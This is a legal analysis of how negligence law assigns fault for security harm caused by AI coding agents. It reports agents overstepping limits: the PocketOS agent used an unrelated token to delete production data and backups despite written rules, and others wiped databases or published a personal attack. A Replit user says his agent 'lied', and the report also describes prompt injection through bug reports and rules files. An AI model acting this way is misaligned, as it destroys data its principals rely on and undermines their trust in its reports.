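# The standard of care for security harm caused by autonomous coding agents

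## How coding agents cause security harm and how negligence law assigns fault

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks by writing code, running commands and using tools, with limited human direction. Coding agents sometimes write insecure software or run commands that do immediate damage. When that happens, a court may have to decide who pays. The decision depends largely on the standard of care, which is the level of caution the law requires. A person or company that falls below this standard, and so harms someone to whom it owed care, is negligent and must pay compensation.

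The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software products in general. Kemper notes in *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025) that the United States has no equivalent, only rules for particular sectors and ordinary liability law. In the United States, liability for security harm from coding agents therefore falls largely under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another for a wrongful injury. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects tort law to govern most of what happens at the frontier of AI until regulation catches up.

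Commentators all use the terms of negligence law, but they disagree about who should be liable for the harm and how careful that party had to be. Some would hold the business that uses the agent to ordinary reasonable care. Others would hold software developers to a professional standard, as the law does doctors. Some would make sellers of coding agents liable for defects, as carmakers are. Others would treat the agent's actions as those of whoever was running it, and still others want legislatures to write the standard into statute.

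### From instruction to finished change

Four parties are involved when a coding agent changes software. The programmer instructs the agent and accepts its work. The deployer is the business that runs the agent, uses or ships what it produces, and usually employs the programmer. The vendor sells the agent. The model developer trains the AI model inside the agent and may be the same company as the vendor. In this report, "operator" means whoever is running the agent when it acts. The operator is normally the deployer, but a model developer that tests its own agent is the operator during the test.

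A coding agent takes instructions from both its developer and its user. The developer writes a system prompt, a standing set of background instructions that limits what the model will do, and the user's request operates within those limits. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes the result as a nested set of instructions from two or more people.

An agent works in a loop. In the sequence described in *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the user gives an instruction, the agent breaks it into subgoals, and then it picks tools, runs them, evaluates the results and perhaps rewrites its subgoals, repeating these steps as many times as the task needs. A coding agent uses much the same tools as a programmer. To speed up a slow web page, it might search the project for the relevant code, edit three files, install a package, run the tests, read the error message from a failed test, edit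 again, and submit the finished change for approval. Current agents can also reach the network and push code to shared repositories, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice. Many developers switch on auto-accept, a setting under which the agent works with the developer's full permissions and seldom stops for confirmation. In the most extreme form of this practice, which programmers call vibe coding, the user never examines the code and relies on further prompts for all the checking.

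Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email reads the draft before deciding whether to send it. With an agent, Yao observes, a long, branching series of steps lies between the request and the result, and neither the user nor the developer may have seen most of it. Yao recounts a February 2026 incident in which a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had written and published a personal attack after the project rejected its code. The operator had reportedly given the agent short prompts and a broad assignment (find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the project, write a blog) and had not read the post before it was published. The harm in that case was to a reputation, but security harm can also arise from a step that no human chose or reviewed.

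### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025) defines a bug as an error in software that makes the system behave in an unanticipated or undesirable way, typically because the developer failed to consider some unusual situation. A vulnerability is a bug that a malicious person could use to degrade the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data (to read it, alter it or block access to it). An exploit is the code or process that uses a vulnerability to get past a security barrier.

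A bug in how a database handles unexpected input may simply produce an error message. The bug is also a vulnerability if someone can craft input that makes the database reveal or erase its data.

Bugs and vulnerabilities are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Many bugs are vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only once someone discovers a new way to exploit them, and engineers can argue at length about whether a given bug is a vulnerability. This matters for fault because a court judges a defendant by what a careful person could have foreseen at the time.

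A vulnerability is also harmless until somebody attacks it, whereas an ordinary bug can do just as much damage without an attacker. Musser compares two disasters that each disabled computers at businesses around the world and cost about $10 billion. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers inserted the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by a Ukrainian company. In 2024, no attacker was involved; the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its own product.

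### Four routes to harm

In the most familiar case, the agent writes a vulnerability, the deployer ships it, and an attacker later exploits it. Kemper traces some of these flaws to training data, since models learn from public code repositories, which are full of insecure practices and outdated components. Agents also sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. They tend to repeat the same false names, so an attacker can register one, fill the package with malware and wait for an agent to install it. The victim is often a stranger to everyone who built the software, such as a customer of the deployer whose personal details the attacker takes.

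An agent can also destroy or expose its own user's data without any attacker being involved. Kemper mentions an AI coding assistant that wiped out a company's database. Exposure can be harder to notice, because coding tools send surrounding material to the model provider along with the request, including open files and terminal text. OWASP warns that this material may contain passwords, personal data or trade secrets. The deployer normally suffers the harm, and it has a contract with the vendor and could in principle have bargained over the risk.

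Coding agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as bug reports, documentation, error messages, and web pages. An attacker can sometimes take control of an agent by planting instructions in this text, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. In OWASP's example, an attacker files a bug report containing hidden instructions, a developer tells the agent to fix the bug, and the agent reads the report and follows the instructions. Attackers can also target the agent's rules files, which are plain-text files that guide every later session, so one successful edit continues to affect the agent. A misdirected agent with full developer permissions can do as much harm as an intruder at the developer's own machine.

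The remaining route is intrusion, where the agent itself breaks into a third party's systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is an example. Agents have the skill to do this. By April 2026, according to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic was reporting that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An agent might attack an outsider because its user wanted it to, because someone had injected instructions, or because it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued something neither its user nor its developer intended. Krook offers these three explanations for AI crime generally. They imply very different degrees of human blame, even though the attacks may look the same from outside.

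A single case can involve more than one route. For example, hidden instructions in a bug report might lead an agent to weaken a login check, which a thief exploits months later. Identifying the routes still matters because several of the legal questions below depend on whether a criminal's act came between the defendant's conduct and the loss, and on whether the victim had a contract with the defendant.

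### The elements of negligence

LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an open textbook chapter, lists four elements that a claimant must establish: duty, breach, causation and damages. Lawyers often count five because causation has two parts, factual and proximate. A claim fails if any element is missing.

The first element of negligence is duty. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to physically harm other people or their property. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, explains that this duty does not come from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Duties are narrower for other kinds of injury, including financial loss, which is the important one for software.

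Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is measured by what a hypothetical reasonable person would do. Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Negligence (of all persons); definition* (2025), an act is negligent if a reasonably prudent person would foresee that it involved an unreasonable risk of injury and, exercising ordinary care, would not do it. Failing to act is negligent only if the defendant had a duty to act and a prudent person would have done so. The test is objective, so it makes no difference that a programmer sincerely thought the code was safe. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, part of an open casebook, points out that what counts as reasonable can change over time, and negligence law has adapted to new technology in this way before. Customary practice in a trade is evidence of what is reasonable, but courts do not have to accept it as sufficient.

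Judges have tried to say more exactly what makes a risk unreasonable, and the best-known attempt came out of a shipping accident. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, the barge and five others broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her below the waterline. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat. Nobody knew that she was leaking, because her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Had her owner been careless in leaving her unattended? In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner would be liable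 if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm discounted by its likelihood. The court held that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours, and it cut the owner's compensation for the sinking accordingly.

Hand put no figures into his formula, and courts rarely can, but it identifies what to weigh. Applying it properly means comparing the burden of one particular extra precaution with the amount by which that precaution would have reduced the expected loss. A precaution that would not have helped counts for nothing, however severe the loss. The claimant chooses which missing precaution to complain of, so if the complaint is that nobody ran a ten-minute test, the defendant does not answer it by showing that a full security audit would have been too expensive.

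The test for factual cause is whether the harm would have happened without the breach. If a programmer approved a change without reading it, but would have missed the flaw even on a careful reading, the failure to read did not cause a theft that exploited the flaw. Writers on AI discuss factual cause less than breach, but in cases involving coding agents it may be just as hard for claimants to prove, because it depends on what human reviewers catch.

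Proximate cause limits liability to consequences that are closely enough connected to the careless act. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that distils American case law into reference works called Restatements, now prefers the term "scope of liability". In security cases, the difficulty is explaining why a software developer should be liable for a theft that a criminal committed. The 1965 *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* gives part of the answer: an act may be negligent because of the risk of harm through a third person's foreseeable action. For example, leaving a door open is careless because a burglar might come in. But CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reprints a landlord case that sets out another traditional rule: someone who is not a public official does not usually have to shield other people from crime.

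The two rules are mostly compatible if one asks whether the defendant merely stood by or did something that created the opportunity for harm. Shipping vulnerable software seems to create that opportunity. But Musser sees an obstacle, because tort law is especially reluctant to make defendants guard against harm by criminals when they would owe nothing for carelessly causing the same kind of harm directly, as is often the case with financial loss.

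Negligence liability depends on foresight, and Yao argues that autonomous agents make harm harder to foresee for both developers and users. A developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict the path an agent will take through an underspecified task. Some scholars reply that courts need only ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, because alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this may establish some kind of duty but doubts that it helps courts divide fault among several parties.

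A deployer that ships unreviewed code can foresee that some of it will be insecure and that attackers will look for the flaws. Negligence law normally requires foresight only of the general kind of harm, so the argument that the deployer could not have foreseen the harm seems weak for flawed code. It is stronger where an agent asked to do something harmless attacks a stranger's network.

### The ladder of fault

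Negligence is the lowest of three grades of fault in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whose volume on physical and emotional harm appeared in 2010. Recklessness is the next grade, and intent is the highest. Strict liability is separate from these grades and does not require proof of carelessness.

Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious risk that the defendant could easily have reduced. Section 2 of the Restatement requires that the person know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in the same situation. It also requires that the precaution be so slight a burden, compared with the size of the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference. In terms of the Hand formula, B is a small fraction of P × L and the defendant knew enough to see that. An earlier Restatement, which *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (Rapp, 2008) examines at length, instead defined recklessness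 by a risk "substantially greater" than the one needed for negligence.

Neither version is easy to apply. Rapp found considerable confusion among courts about where recklessness begins, partly because people who take extreme risks often fail to appreciate them, and so do not consciously disregard them. A programmer who has approved two hundred changes without incident, and no longer really thinks about the next one, might be an example. Rapp also raised, but did not resolve, the question of how an organisation can be conscious of a risk. Some courts also use the term gross negligence for an extreme departure from reasonable care. Depending on the state, it may mean the same as recklessness or something slightly less.

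Under section 1 of the Restatement, reprinted in CALI's *Intent*, a person intends a consequence by acting either with the purpose of producing it or "knowing that the consequence is substantially certain to result." Knowing that it is very likely is not enough. *Villa v. Derouen*, a 1993 Louisiana case in the same chapter, shows which consequence must be intended. As a prank, a welder released gas from his torch between a colleague's legs, and the gas ignited and burned the colleague. The jury found no intentional wrong, but the appeal court reversed. Battery consists of unwanted contact, and the welder must have meant the gas to touch his colleague or known that it would. It did not matter that he never meant to burn anyone. By the same reasoning, a person who deliberately sends an agent into someone else's computer could not escape a finding of intent by showing that he expected it to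 do no damage.

The Texas Supreme Court has said that the knowledge form of intent has proven difficult to apply, especially where injured workers try to show that an employer knew an accident would happen. Plaintiffs could make a similar argument about coding agents, because a company that runs an agent thousands of times may be practically certain that some run will go wrong without knowing which one or whom it will hurt.

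An AI system has no legal personhood and, as Krook explains, cannot form intent in the legal sense. Fault must therefore lie with a person or company, or a rule must attribute the agent's conduct to one of them.

A lot of money can depend on which grade of fault the claimant proves. The following summary is based on Rapp's survey of American law, which varies by state.

| Issue | Negligence | Recklessness | Intent |
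|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | Generally unavailable | Available | Usually available |
| Contract term waiving liability | Can defeat the claim | Often ineffective | Often ineffective |
| Immunity of public bodies | Generally applies | Often gives way | Often gives way |
| Claimant's own carelessness | Reduces or bars recovery | Does not bar recovery; courts differ on reducing it | Traditionally no defence |
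| Liability insurance | Usually pays | Usually pays | Usually excludes the loss |
| Contribution from other wrongdoers | Available | Available | Typically unavailable |
| Bankruptcy | Can wipe out the debt | Can usually wipe out the debt | Debt survives |
| Time limit for suing | Longer | Longer | Typically shorter |

Proving recklessness rather than negligence mostly helps the claimant. It makes punitive damages possible, which go beyond the claimant's actual loss, and it can defeat the waivers that software contracts routinely contain. Proving intent can hurt the claimant as well as help, because the insurer may then not pay. A claimant suing a small deployer with few assets could be better off proving only recklessness.

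### The economic loss rule

Security failures often cause losses that negligence law does not compensate. The economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury to the claimant's person or property. Software is unusually exposed to this rule because most software, on its own, can only shut down computers, leak information or delete it, and Musser classes all of that as purely economic injury. Courts have let claims proceed over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall in an open intersection, but in those cases the code controlled a physical object. Musser concludes that the rule leaves software developers nearly immune from tort claims.

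Courts justify the rule in two ways. When the parties are strangers, courts worry that liability could grow out of control. A physical accident usually has a limited number of victims, but financial harm spreads from one business to the next, and a moment's inattention could ruin even a wealthy defendant. If the parties have a contract, they could have agreed who would bear the loss if the product failed, and they probably set the price with that in mind, so a court should hold them to their bargain and not let tort law override it.

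Both justifications arise in cases about coding agents. A deployer whose database the agent wiped has a contract with the vendor and will face the argument that it should have negotiated better terms, though the vendor usually sets them. Software companies routinely disclaim warranties and limit their liability in standard forms, and courts usually enforce those forms. A customer whose details a thief stole from the deployer's website has no contract with the vendor or the model developer, and will face the argument about unlimited liability instead.

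The rule does not protect a defendant who causes financial loss intentionally, for example by fraud, which is one more reason the grade of fault matters. Professional malpractice is also a well-established exception. States disagree about how far the rule reaches. Florida confines it to product liability. In litigation over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the rule in eleven states and concluded that in six of them it did not on its face bar the claims. Whether a negligence suit over a data theft can proceed may therefore depend on the state.

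### The file-upload example

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a website where customers keep accounts, and it subscribes to a coding agent from a vendor that built the agent on another company's model. One of the company's programmers tells the agent to let customers upload documents to their accounts and view them later. The agent writes the feature in a few minutes. Its code checks that a visitor has logged in but omits the authorisation check, which would confirm that the requested account belongs to the visitor.

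The agent also writes tests, all of which pass. In each one, a customer logs in, uploads a file and gets the same file back. No test checks whether a customer can get another customer's file. The programmer sees that the tests pass and approves the change without reading it, and the company releases the feature. Some weeks later, a thief opens an account and notices that the web address of his file contains his account number. He changes the number and sees a stranger's record. He then writes a short script to go through the numbers in order and takes the records of 40,000 customers, including their names, addresses and scanned identity documents. Nobody is physically injured and no equipment is damaged, but the company pays for an investigation and for letters to its customers, and some customers lose money to fraud.

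Passing tests are weak evidence of care when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. OWASP advises that such tests provide no independent assurance, and that the developer who accepts and commits the code is responsible for it. OWASP is a security organisation, so a court would still have to decide what reasonable care required.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful reading would have taken $200 of the programmer's time, that the theft cost everyone together $4 million, or $100 a record, and that reading such changes lowers the chance of such a theft by one in a thousand. Under the Hand formula, the reading would have avoided $4,000 in expected loss, twenty times its cost, so skipping it was careless. If reading lowered the chance by less than one in 20,000, skipping it would not have been careless. An extra test, in which one customer asks for another's file,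 might have cost $20 and would certainly have caught this flaw.

To prove causation, the customers would have to show that a programmer who read the change would have noticed the missing line, which is harder than noticing an incorrect one. The thief's crime would probably not defeat the claim by itself, since theft is what an authorisation check is meant to prevent. But the economic loss rule might defeat it. In a state that applies the rule strictly, the customers could prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness let the thief in, and still recover nothing in negligence for the money they lost.

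## The case for holding the business that uses the agent to reasonable care

On the simplest view of the file-upload example, the company that ran the website should compensate its customers if it failed to take reasonable care, just as it would if a new employee had written the faulty code. Supporters of this position see no need for a new legal category because a coding agent is a tool, the deployer chose to use it, and negligence law already covers careless use of tools. However, Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars assume AI is uniquely disruptive and doubt that tort law should hold either developers or deployers liable for the harm it causes.

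### What the deployer controls

The deployer decides what to ask the agent to build, which systems the agent can access, how thoroughly its work is checked, and whether to release it. In the file-upload example, the company knew that the new feature would hold scanned identity documents, while the vendor and the model developer did not. The company could also have required its programmer to read the change. In negligence cases, courts consider what precautions a defendant could have taken, and the deployer can usually take more of them than anyone else.

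The deployer's duty also predates the agent. The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Vibe coding, Real liability*, advises clients that an organisation remains responsible for the personal information it collects whether an employee, a contractor or an AI assistant wrote the application. The company is also liable for its programmer's mistakes, because an employer normally has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The customers could rely on the programmer's carelessness in approving the change unread, and would not have to show that management did anything wrong.

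Another argument is fairness. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that if blame moved to the manufacturer whenever a machine was involved, a business could shed its duty of care by "buying a fancier computer". We do not blame the carmaker, for example, when a driver cannot operate the car.

Practising lawyers mostly expect courts to take this approach. Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) includes interviews with several. Matthew Wilson, whose firm represents plaintiffs, sees possible liability whenever private information entrusted to a company gets out, whether a human or an agent made the error. Justine Phillips of Baker McKenzie expects lawsuits to push companies to document how they used coding agents, so they can show they met a reasonable security standard. Phillips's account is closer to negligence law, because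 Wilson's, taken literally, would amount to strict liability, since thieves sometimes get past careful companies. These are predictions by people who sell legal services in the field, and as of May 2026 no federal court had ruled on a data breach that exploited vibe-coded software.

### Reasonable security in federal enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has brought data-security cases for more than twenty years under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, in a case about three intrusions at the hotel group Wyndham, the Third Circuit Court of Appeals held that the FTC could apply this test to weak data security. The court described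 the test as a cost-benefit analysis of the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security, which are essentially the variables in the Hand formula.

One of the FTC's early cases closely resembles the file-upload example. The music retailer Tower Records redesigned its online checkout, and the new version let visitors who entered a valid order number see another customer's personal details. In 2004 the FTC alleged that Tower had failed to properly check how it wrote and revised its web applications, or to test them adequately. These allegations did not depend on who had written the code. Tower had promised customers it protected their data, so the FTC charged it with deception, and Tower settled.

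FTC practice supports a negligence claim only indirectly. Victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, and most of the agency's cases end in settlements that bind no other company. Courts have also objected that the standard is vague. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit set aside an FTC order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme, because the order was not specific enough about what the company had to do.

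### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English law seems to lead to a similar result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, considers harm that nobody set out to cause. It does not bind courts, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

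Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires a person who did wrong and an AI system is not a legal person. In England, a business that deploys an agent is therefore liable for a programmer's careless use of it, but not automatically for whatever the agent does. The claimant must show that a person was at fault, unless the business owed one of the few duties it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients.

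In a passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considered a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on how capable and autonomous the system was and how closely the defendant supervised it, or should have. Careless users are more exposed to liability than the developers of general-purpose models because, as A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains, such a model has so many uses that it may be difficult to show that its developer could have foreseen the one that caused the harm.

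The statement says that a professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's outputs is likely to be negligent, as is one who adopts a new system without investigating whether it suits the task. It also says that a court can draw inferences in the claimant's favour if the defendant's failure to keep records makes it hard to establish what happened.

The statement does not cover data protection law, which would matter a great deal in the file-upload example. In the UK and the EU, that law separately requires businesses to secure the personal data they control and gives individuals a right to compensation.

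### California's AB 316

The law firm Penningtons, in *AI liability enters the real world*, expects English judges to be unimpressed by the argument that "the AI did it". California has legislated against that argument through Assembly Bill 316, which added section 1714.46 to its Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2026.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system, with any level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". This includes a coding agent, because it infers from an instruction which files to change.

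Subsection (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. In the file-upload example, this covers the model developer, the vendor that built the agent on the model, and the company that used the agent. None of them may assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent left out the authorisation check on its own. The subsection also applies to claims other than negligence.

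The first paragraph of subsection (c) still lets a defendant raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The wording is a little odd, because the plaintiff must normally prove causation and foreseeability, but it is clearly meant to let the company argue that a careful reader would have missed the flaw. The second paragraph allows evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", so the company could also argue that the vendor sold a badly tested agent. An attempt to assign a share of the fault to the agent itself should fail, because the agent is not a legal person and the argument would bring back the defence that subsection (b) removes.

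Much of subsection (c) came from an industry objection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

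AB 316 bars a deployer from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it probably changes less than it appears to. The Judiciary Committee's analysts knew of no defendant who had won with that defence. They cited Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. Plaintiffs in California must still prove every element of their claims, and AB 316 does not change the economic loss rule. A deployer can also still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on how broadly the court describes the event.

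### How much review is reasonable

The earlier Hand calculation for the file-upload example assumed that reading the change would lower the chance of a $4 million theft by one in a thousand. Suppose that figure has three parts, all invented: 2% of agent-written changes that affect access to customer records contain a flaw of this kind, thieves exploit one such flaw in ten, and a careful reader catches half of them. Reading one change then lowers the chance of a theft by

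0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001

As before, that is worth $4,000, while the programmer's time costs $200. In a real case, expert witnesses would replace these guesses with studies of error rates and of what reviewers catch.

Suppose the company merges 300 agent changes a day. If every change were as risky as the upload feature, the answer would be the same, because the costs and benefits of reading would grow together. But most changes adjust wording, layout or internal housekeeping. Say only two a day affect access to customer records. Reading any one of the other 298 lowers the chance of a $4 million theft by, say, one in a million, which is worth $4.

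| Policy | Cost per day | Expected loss avoided per day |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 300 changes | $60,000 | $9,192 |
| Read only the two sensitive changes | $400 | $8,000 |

The company would be careless if it had no way to pick out the two changes that mattered, but not merely because it left routine changes unread, since reading every change costs more than six times what it saves. Sending every change to one reviewer would not solve the problem, because the reviewer would have 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

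High volume also makes some precautions more worthwhile. Over 250 working days, the company merges 500 sensitive changes. Without review, each carries a 0.2% chance of a theft, so the company should expect about one theft a year, which is hardly a remote possibility. Suppose a $50,000 automated test, which tries to open each customer's records from another customer's account, would catch 80% of such flaws. For a single change, the test would avoid $6,400 of expected loss, so the formula would not require it. Over a year's changes, however, it would avoid $3.2 million, far more than it costs. Even if a business has good reason not to read all of the hundreds of changes it merges each day, it therefore has very little excuse for not automating its checks.

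### Precautions that current guidance treats as ordinary

A court can look to published guidance for evidence of customary practice. OWASP's advice on coding agents overlaps heavily with the rules that Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, gives its staff. The table applies the main precautions to the file-upload example.

| Precaution | What it involves | Effect in the file-upload example |
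|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Run the agent in an isolated environment, with only the commands and network access the task needs | None, since the agent did only what the programmer asked |
| Separate production credentials | Keep passwords and keys for live systems out of the agent's reach; use short-lived credentials | None |
| Scanning | Run the same automated scanners on agent code as on human code; block known vulnerabilities | Uncertain, since a missing check is harder to detect than a known bad pattern |
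| Human review of sensitive code | Read every changed file; write tests for login and authorisation by hand | Would probably have exposed the flaw |
| Logs | Record who approved each change and which tool and model produced it | Would not have prevented the theft, but would help to prove what happened |

OWASP warns that agents routinely edit files outside their assigned task, and that reviewers who focus on the requested change miss those edits. A company that reviews only sensitive changes should therefore identify them by which files changed, not by the agent's description of its work. Berkeley Lab reserves fully autonomous operation for isolated environments and recommends approving each edit to production code individually.

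Corporate Compliance Insights warns that plaintiffs may cite a company's internal AI policy as evidence of the standard of care. A company that requires someone to read all 300 of an agent's changes, but ignores that rule, could therefore fare worse in court than one that follows a more modest policy.

### PocketOS and Amazon

Jer Crane's company PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent, sold by Cursor and running a model from Anthropic, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential that did not match. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds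 and also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Railway eventually recovered the data and changed its system so that users can undo such deletions for 48 hours, Tom's Hardware reports.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Railway did not warn that the token could also delete live data or ask for confirmation. These are serious criticisms, and a court might well find both vendors at fault.

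A court could also find that PocketOS had not taken reasonable care, because it kept the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane says he did not know how much the token could do, but the test is what a careful business would have known. By his own account, Railway's users had been asking for more limited tokens for years, and its documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane also complains that the agent broke written safety rules and concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", which is a good reason for deployers not to rely on them. If the rental firms sued, PocketOS would have to answer for its own share of the fault and could try to recover the rest from its suppliers.

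Crane is an interested party and had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote. He also relies heavily on the agent's written "confession", which is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Others have taken more of the blame themselves. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev describes how an agent ran a command that wiped the live systems behind his online course platform. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the wipe, and Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

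According to a Financial Times report cited by The Standard, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes in December 2025, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers went down for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the disruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one region and that no customers had asked about it.

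Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to say that AI was not the cause. But it was also the deployer, and its explanation is close to an admission that someone gave the agent too much access. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the agent had the same permissions as the engineers using it, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In a US federal court, a plaintiff generally could not use that change to prove that Amazon had been negligent, but could use it to show that peer review was feasible if Amazon denied it. Human error and the agent's choice may both have caused the outage. Negligence law does not require a single cause, so the misconfigured access can count as a breach even if Amazon is wrong that AI was not a cause.

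### Errors that users cannot foresee

Selbst would like negligence law to keep holding users of AI to reasonable care but doubts that it can. A breach of duty makes sense only if some level of care would have prevented the harm, and Selbst argues that with many AI tools, more care does not make errors less likely. For example, people who use software to flag unusual network traffic have no independent idea of what normal traffic looks like, so they cannot tell when the software is wrong. Its errors become statistical certainties rather than anyone's fault, and the people they injure regularly lose in court.

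Selbst's argument is weaker for tools that do what humans can already do, because humans can recognise the tools' mistakes. For example, anyone can see that a self-driving car has hit something. Most code is similar, since programmers can read it and know what an authorisation check is. But Selbst also stresses the limits of human attention, which matter more when an agent produces hundreds of changes a day. If agents come to write software that no reviewer can follow, Selbst's argument will apply in full.

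Supporters of deployer liability also argue more generally that known error rates make errors foreseeable, even if nobody can predict which change will contain a flaw. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that plaintiffs can increasingly point to widely recognised risks such as hallucination (an AI system's confident false statements) and overreliance. The UK taskforce likewise asked whether acts "of the kind" were foreseeable. After an agent from the company Replit wiped his database in July 2025, one user told Fortune (2025) that he now knew AI systems "lie" and would have challenged what the agent told him. Later deployers can read about such incidents, so they will find it harder to say that they were surprised.

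The reply establishes foreseeability, but a claimant must also identify a reasonable precaution that the business failed to take. Suppose the business knows that 2% of its agent's changes contain flaws, that no affordable check would find them, and that human programmers do no better. It is hard to say what the business should have done differently, since using human programmers instead would not have reduced the risk.

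The case against the deployer is therefore strongest where a precaution works without anyone having to predict the error. Separate credentials prevent an agent from deleting a live database, whatever leads it to try. The $20 test in the file-upload example would have caught the missing authorisation check regardless of who wrote the code, so a court would probably find the company careless for not running it. If the flaw had been one that neither a careful reader nor a sensible test would catch, the company would not have been negligent, and the customers would have had to bear the loss.

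## The case for a professional standard of care in software development

A jury that hears the file-upload case must decide whether a sensible company would have read the change or run one more test. It can find the company careless even if every other company in the industry works the same way. Supporters of a professional standard want to leave most of that decision to software developers instead of juries, as the law does with doctors and lawyers. They argue mainly that software fails even when competent people write it carefully, and that outsiders who learn of a failure tend to assume someone was careless.

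### Customary care

In *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, the law professor Bryan Choi illustrates the difference with a home inspector who misses a serious defect. Even if the inspector proves that he followed the industry's standard checklist, the jury may decide that the checklist was inadequate. A doctor has a stronger defence, because the jury may consider only whether the doctor followed practices that peers in the same field accept, not whether those practices were reasonable. Lawyers call this the customary care standard, and a claim that a professional fell below it is a claim for malpractice.

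*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes several other rules that come with customary care. The claimant normally needs an expert witness to say what the custom is, unless anybody could recognise the mistake. The defendant may rely on a "school of thought" that most practitioners reject. Many states also require a member of the profession to certify in writing that the claim has merit. These rules all help defendants, but professionals cannot waive their liability for malpractice by contract, whereas software companies routinely waive theirs.

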